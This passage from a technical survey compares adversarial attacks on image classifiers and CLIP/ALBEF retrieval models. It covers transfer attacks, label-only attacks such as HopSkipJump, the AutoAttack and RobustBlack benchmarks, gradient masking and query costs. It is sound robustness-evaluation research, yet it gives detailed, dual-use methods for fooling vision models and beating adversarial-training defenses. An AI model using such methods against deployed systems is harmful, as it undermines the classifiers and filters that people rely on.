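| Image only | 20.3% | 21.2% |
| One word only | 22.7% | 58.0% |
| Both | 41.0% | 70.3% |

When ALBEF searched for an image, changing one word of the caption caused most of the attack's effect. The attacker may not control that text, because the user supplies it in an image search.

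Attacks on early features did not always transfer best. FD-UAP, which attacks low-level image features, succeeded on 8.6% of caption searches with ALBEF, compared with 13.1% for ETU, another attack that changes only the image. Transfer between versions of CLIP was usually much stronger than transfer from CLIP to ALBEF, which suggests that transfer depends on how a model learned its features as well as on which layer they come from.

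### Where shared features don't explain the results

Feature similarity between two networks is symmetric, but transfer between them often isn't. Hashemi and colleagues' perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 86.2% of images when built on ResNet-152, but one built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 36.3%. Nakka and Salzmann's middle-layer generator had the same imbalance, with fooling rates of 99.1% and 68.4%. Similar features may make transfer possible, but success also depends on which features the surrogate leads the generator to attack.

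Adversarially trained targets are a harder test. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate and a budget of 16, Nakka and Salzmann measured how many percentage points each attack added to the target's error rate:

| Defense | GAP | Naseer | Middle-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising the image first | 33.1 | 31.4 | 43.9 |
| Training on other models' adversarial examples | 27.2 | 25.6 | 33.7 |
| Training with projected gradient descent | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

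The middle-layer loss was the strongest attack on the first two defenses and the weakest on the third. It probably failed there because its perturbations are repeating textures, and a network trained on strong adversarial examples has learned to rely less on small changes in texture. Nakka and Salzmann object that this defense is unattractive in practice because the network in the last row already misclassified 53.7% of clean images, but that doesn't explain why the attack failed.

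Wang and colleagues found much the same. Their adversarially trained target misclassified 41.1% of images from Nakka and Salzmann's generator and 39.7% of images from a basic iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Even with the weakest generator, the error rate was 38.4%, so most of these errors probably occur without any attack.

A different transfer attack, DRA, did fool that target, causing errors on 70.8% of images. DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how images of each class are distributed, and it uses no generator. Improving the surrogate can therefore work where using a feature loss on an ordinary surrogate fails.

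*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the feature explanation. Its attack uses an ordinary class-output loss but changes an image's compressed representation in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, instead of its pixels. It optimizes each image separately and randomly resizes and crops the image at each step. The resulting perturbations are smooth, with little fine texture.

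With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Shaar and colleagues' attack succeeded on 71.3% of images against the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 49.5% for the best feature-based attack. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, the best feature-based attack did better, at 98.2% to 92.8%. The comparison favors Shaar and colleagues' attack because it penalizes changes above 16/255 rather than forbidding them, so some pixels may exceed the budget. Still, the results suggest that for transfer between different architectures, the kind of perturbation an attacker allows can matter more than the layer used in the loss.

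## How do gray-box attacks compare with full-access and label-only attacks?

An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge. Full access includes the scores, and the scores include the label, so under the same perturbation budget, query limit and computing power, the best possible attacks must rank like this:

full access ≥ all scores ≥ label only

Each term is the highest success rate that any attack with that access could reach. Adding a surrogate can't lower any of these rates, for the same reason. But we can't use this argument to rank an attacker who has scores and no surrogate against one who has a surrogate and no queries, because neither can work out the other's information from their own.

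Nobody knows the best possible attacks, and published attacks often don't follow this order. In the top-1 experiment described earlier, for example, a label-only attack mostly beat two attacks that also used a confidence score. When this happens in a fair comparison, either the attack with more access uses it poorly or the extra information is misleading.

### Attacking with labels alone

A score-based attack can start from the original image and search for a way across the class boundary. A label-only attack can't do this because nearby images in every direction have the same label. As Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks, a label-only attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it toward the original without letting the label change back. The starting image may be random noise or a photograph of something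 else, so the attack uses most of its queries to shrink a very large perturbation.

*Back in Black* calls Boundary Attack the first prominent label-only attack. In each round, the attack takes a random step sideways and a small step toward the original image, and keeps the result if the target still misclassifies it. The image gradually moves along the class boundary. Each query reveals only whether the target misclassifies the image, so it provides at most one bit of information.

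HopSkipJump uses the answers to estimate which way the boundary faces:

1. Search between the original and the misclassified image for a point x_b on the boundary. Ten queries, each halving the interval, narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.
2. Add N small random changes u₁, u₂ and so on to x_b, and query the target once for each.
3. Average the changes, counting each one positively if the target misclassifies the result and negatively if it doesn't.
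4. Move in the resulting direction, further into the misclassified region. Then return to step 1.

Khine and colleagues write the estimate in step 3 as

(1/N) · Σ φ(x_b + σuₖ) uₖ

where φ is 1 for a misclassified image and −1 otherwise, and σ sets the size of the changes. This is close to the NES estimate, except that φ records only the direction in which the score moved. Take the two-entry example used earlier for NES, in which the true gradient was (3, −1). Steps along (1, 1) and (1, −1) both raise the score, so an attacker at the boundary gets two positive answers and an average of (1, 0). NES recovered (3, −1) exactly, but (1, 0) is only about 18 degrees off.

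The loss from seeing only labels is modest in large images too. If the boundary is flat and the image has n entries, N label-only queries give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about √(2N / πn). With N measured slopes, the cosine is about √(N/n). Reaching a cosine of 0.1 on an image with 150,528 entries would therefore take about 2,400 label-only queries, or about 3,000 queries with NES, which uses two per slope.

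By this calculation, a label-only attacker's main problem is having to work at the decision boundary. An attacker with scores can tell whether a change helps at any point, including within the perturbation budget around the original image, but a label-only attacker can tell only where the class is about to change. The nearest such point the attacker has found may be far outside the budget. When Khine and colleagues ran untargeted HopSkipJump against a ResNet-50, the structural similarity between the altered and original images (where 1 means identical) was 0.55 after 1,000 queries and 0.94 after 10,000.

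SignFlip is designed for L∞ budgets. Each round slightly reduces the largest permitted change, reverses the sign of the change at some randomly chosen entries, and keeps the result if the target still misclassifies it. Like SignHunter, it exploits the fact that the signs matter most under this norm.

### The same models, images and budget

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 attacks without full access on the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs and compared them with AutoAttack, the standard full-access test. All were untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. One target was an ordinary ResNet-50 and another was a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. A third was Swin-L, a large transformer that had gone through a more elaborate version of such training. These are some of the success rates:

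| Access | Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | AutoAttack | Not given | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Scores | Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Scores and surrogates | TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Scores and surrogates | BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Labels | SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Surrogate, no queries | LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

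BASES combines ten surrogates and uses the target's outputs to set the weight of each. LGV trains one surrogate a little further and collects the slightly different versions produced along the way.

On the ordinary network, a transfer attack with no queries did at least as well as attacks that used scores. On the hardened networks, AutoAttack did best, followed by Square Attack and then SignFlip, with wide gaps between them, as expected from the ordering argument. TREMBA and BASES were exceptions to this ranking, because they used scores and surrogates but did worse than SignFlip, which used only labels. Both use their surrogates to search for perturbations, and perturbations derived from ordinary surrogates work poorly on a hardened target. An attacker with the same access could have done better by ignoring the surrogates and running Square Attack.

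When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES a hardened surrogate, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above Square Attack's. This was a favorable case, since the surrogate was a smaller Swin model hardened by the same research group as the target. But hardened surrogates cut BASES's success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%. Zheng, Yan and colleagues likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. A surrogate is therefore much more useful to an attacker who knows how the target was trained.

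The gap between score-based and full-access attacks was much wider here than in SignHunter's CIFAR-10 test, where the two were nearly equal. ImageNet images have about 49 times as many entries as CIFAR-10 images, and the budget here was smaller. AutoAttack is also stronger than the plain projected gradient descent used in that test.

The perturbation budget also affects the comparison. Djilani and colleagues report that the gap between ordinary and hardened networks narrowed at 16/255 with twice as many queries, and that Square Attack reached 79%, apparently on the hardened network. They give the same figure for the ordinary network at 4/255, so one of the two may be a mistake. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots each type of attack's results over a range of budgets instead of relying on a single one.

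On ordinary networks, full access mainly saves queries and makes the perturbation smaller. In tests on VGG16 by Wu and colleagues, projected gradient descent, which used full access, fooled the network on 96.1% of ImageNet photographs with an average L2 length of 1,008 on the 0-to-255 scale. SimBA, which used scores, fooled it on 94.7% with an average length of 1,188. When Wu and colleagues tried the same examples on a ResNet-50, those made with projected gradient descent fooled it 39.7% of the time and SimBA's only 2.7%. An attacker who wants to reuse examples on other models may therefore lose more by having only scores.

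Tests by Ilyas and colleagues and by Suya and colleagues showed that, even on ordinary networks, label-only attacks need far more queries than attacks that use confidence scores. Comparisons with weak label-only methods, such as Latent-HSJA, can make the difference look larger than it is.

Surrogate models help attackers whether the target returns scores or only labels. In *BlackboxBench*, the best score-based attack (MCG) and the best label-only attack (CISA) both use surrogates. Among random-search attacks, Square Attack was the best with scores and RayS was the best with labels. Neither benchmark covers attackers who can read the target's own features. The closest evidence is the split-inference experiment, in which intercepted features raised the success rate from 61% to 96%.

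A model's resistance to full-access attacks limits how well any weaker attack could do, but it doesn't show which of two defenses is better against weaker attacks. One target in *RobustBlack* combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack, a full-access attack, had a success rate of only 25.5% against it, the lowest for any model tested. But several transfer attacks did better against this combination than against networks with basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary half was vulnerable to examples built on ordinary surrogates.

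### Why AutoAttack includes a score-based attack

A full-access attack can fail because the target's gradient is misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, even though the network may be as fragile as before. Square Attack changes many pixels by the full budget, so it can push some past a rounding threshold and measure how the score changes.

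When a score-based attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, it is a warning sign that the gradient-based attack was a poor choice of method. An attacker with full access could have run the same score-based attack, so the gradient-based attack's lower success rate is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks:

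- **APGD with cross-entropy:** a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size.
- **APGD with a margin ratio:** the same method with a loss that doesn't change when a defense multiplies all the logits by the same number.
- **FAB:** a gradient-based search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack:** the random search described earlier, which uses only scores.

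An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In all but one of the 49 cases in the original tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defense's own paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. These results are for the whole ensemble, so Square Attack wasn't responsible for every drop.

*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, ranks them using AutoAttack, which runs each attack only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. This saves time and shows what each attack adds. For one defense, Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10% after the gradient-based attacks had finished. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2%.

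The absence of a warning doesn't prove that the gradient is reliable. A defense could weaken all four attacks by hiding its gradient and returning disguised scores like AAA's. A label-only attack would be a useful further check, since it needs neither gradients nor scores. Wu and colleagues note that one such attack, RayS, can help identify models that only seem robust.

### Measuring the value of information

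Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to measure how much each kind of information contributes to an attack's success. They collected 83 recent papers, narrowed them down to 20, and sorted the attacks by what the attacker knew. Because a high error rate is less impressive on a model that already makes many mistakes, they gave each attack a relative performance score:

score = (error rate under attack)² − (error rate on ordinary images)²

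For example, one attack raised a ResNet-50's error rate from 24.4% to 95.6%, which scores 0.956² − 0.244², or about 0.85. Squaring gives more weight to gains made when the error rate is already high. A rise from 25% to 50% scores 0.19, while one from 75% to 100% scores 0.44.

These are some of their results for undefended ImageNet models:

| What the attacker has | Attack | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
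| Weights | SSAH | 98.6% | 0.915 |
| Scores | Pixle | 98.5% | 0.897 |
| Labels | MASSA | 99.5% | 0.916 |
| Surrogates and the training data | BIA | 93.5% | 0.811 |

The label-only attack has the highest score, which couldn't happen if the best attacks were compared under equal conditions. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum took the figures from the original papers, which tested different sets of networks and measured perturbations differently. Pixle limits how many pixels change, MASSA limits the L2 length, and SSAH and BIA limit the largest change. The table supports the conclusion that undefended models fail under almost any kind of access, but it can't show how much an attacker gains from seeing scores as well as labels.

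More surprisingly, they conclude that transfer attacks can be almost as strong as full-access ones when the attacker has the training data and knows the training method. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the best transfer attack, AEG, reached a 92.6% error rate, 7.3 percentage points below the best full-access attack. On defended models, AEG scored 0.167, slightly higher than the full-access attacks, which scored 0.163 and 0.160.

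AEG's result on defended models is weaker than it looks. Four of its five defended targets were trained on examples built on other models, a defense aimed at transfer attacks. The fifth, a network from Mądry's group, was trained on examples built against itself. AEG raised that network's error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%, for a score of 0.030. The full-access attacks were tested on 12 networks from the *RobustBench* leaderboard, and the stronger of the two raised the average error rate from 12.5% to 42.1%. (The paper gives AEG's average error rate on defended models as 47.5%, but its five results average 42.5%.) These figures are consistent with *RobustBlack*'s finding that transfer attacks are far less effective than full-access attacks on strongly hardened models.

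The choice of attack can matter as much as the attacker's level of access. Three full-access attacks in the survey were tested on the same hardened CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 15.1% of ordinary images. SSAH raised the error rate to 21.3%, while the other two raised it to about 47%. Someone who saw only SSAH's result might have concluded that access to the weights helps an attacker little.

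### Equal time and equal access

Papers on transfer attacks usually give each method the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about time instead. They ran targeted transfer attacks on a DenseNet-201 for 100 steps each, then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

The SMI-FGSM attack did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps, but MIDI-FGSM did better when both ran for the same amount of time, because each of its steps took about half as long. Tests with the usual step limit also understated how strong MIDI-FGSM could be. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than 40 steps of another attack, Admix-FGSM.

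In these tests, neither success on the surrogates nor their loss reliably showed when to stop a transfer attack. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterward. Against a hardened Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogates' loss continued to improve. An attacker who can query the target could submit examples from several stages and keep one that works, so even a few labels would help.

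The ranking of query-based attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by number of queries or by running time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to all the replies so far and uses it to choose the next query, while RayS follows a simple search rule. BayesOpt succeeded more often when both used the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded much more often when both ran for the same time. BayesOpt's statistical model stores a number for every pair of queries, so 1,000 queries require a million numbers and 10,000 require 100 million. An attacker who pays for each query might prefer BayesOpt, while one who can query the model for free because it runs in a secure enclave on their own machine would prefer RayS.

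Full-access attacks don't always take less computation than gray-box attacks. Each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which together take roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so 100 steps of projected gradient descent take about as much as 300 queries. Square Attack averaged 74 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, though with a fairly large budget. ZOO, however, took 17 times as long per photograph as the full-access attack it was based on.

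Comparisons also need to give the attackers equal access. ODS-RGF uses surrogates to choose the directions in which it tests the target's scores, and its developers reported that it beat Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They built adversarial examples on the surrogates, submitted them, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed:

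| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The original comparison showed that surrogates are useful, but not that ODS-RGF was a good way to use them. The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. It averaged about 5% as many queries as Square Attack, which suggests that the transferred examples worked on roughly 95% of the images and that few needed a search.

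### Costs over many images

A per-image attack queries the model for every image, while a universal perturbation or a generator takes many queries to prepare and then needs few or none. If preparation takes Q queries and a per-image attack takes q queries per image, the two use the same number of queries after Q/q images. For example, if preparing a universal perturbation took 500,000 queries and a per-image attack took 250, the universal perturbation would use fewer queries in total after 2,000 images.

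This calculation ignores the lower success rate of universal perturbations. Suppose the universal perturbation works on 80% of images and the per-image attack works on all of them. The costs per successful image are then equal at 2,500 images instead of 2,000. The attacker can also combine the two by trying the universal perturbation first, at one query per image, and using the per-image attack on the 20% that remain. This costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 250 = 51 queries per image after preparation, and every image succeeds:

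| Images | Universal only | Per-image only | Universal, then per-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 551,000 |
| 2,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 602,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,010,000 |

The combination needs fewer queries in total than the per-image attack after about 2,500 images. In practice the break-even point would probably be higher, because the remaining images are likely to be harder than average. Zheng, Yan and colleagues found that images far from the class boundary take more queries with every type of query attack. If the remaining images took 500 queries each while the average stayed at 250, the break-even point would rise to about 3,400 images.

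Published attacks show a similar trade-off. Wu and colleagues built their label-only universal perturbation from 500 images in 1,000 rounds. If each round tested both versions of the perturbation on every image, preparation took about a million queries. The perturbation fooled VGG16 on 77.4% of new photographs, compared with 94.7% for SimBA, and was more than three times as long as SimBA's. An attacker with a strict limit on perturbation size might not be able to use it, however many images they had.

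The break-even point also depends on how long the target stays the same. If the operator replaces the model after 1,000 images, an attacker who expected to attack 10,000 loses most of the benefit of the preparation. Some of that benefit may carry over to the new model, because universal perturbations often transfer between models. The one that Wu and colleagues built on VGG16 also fooled VGG19 on 68.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 43.1%.
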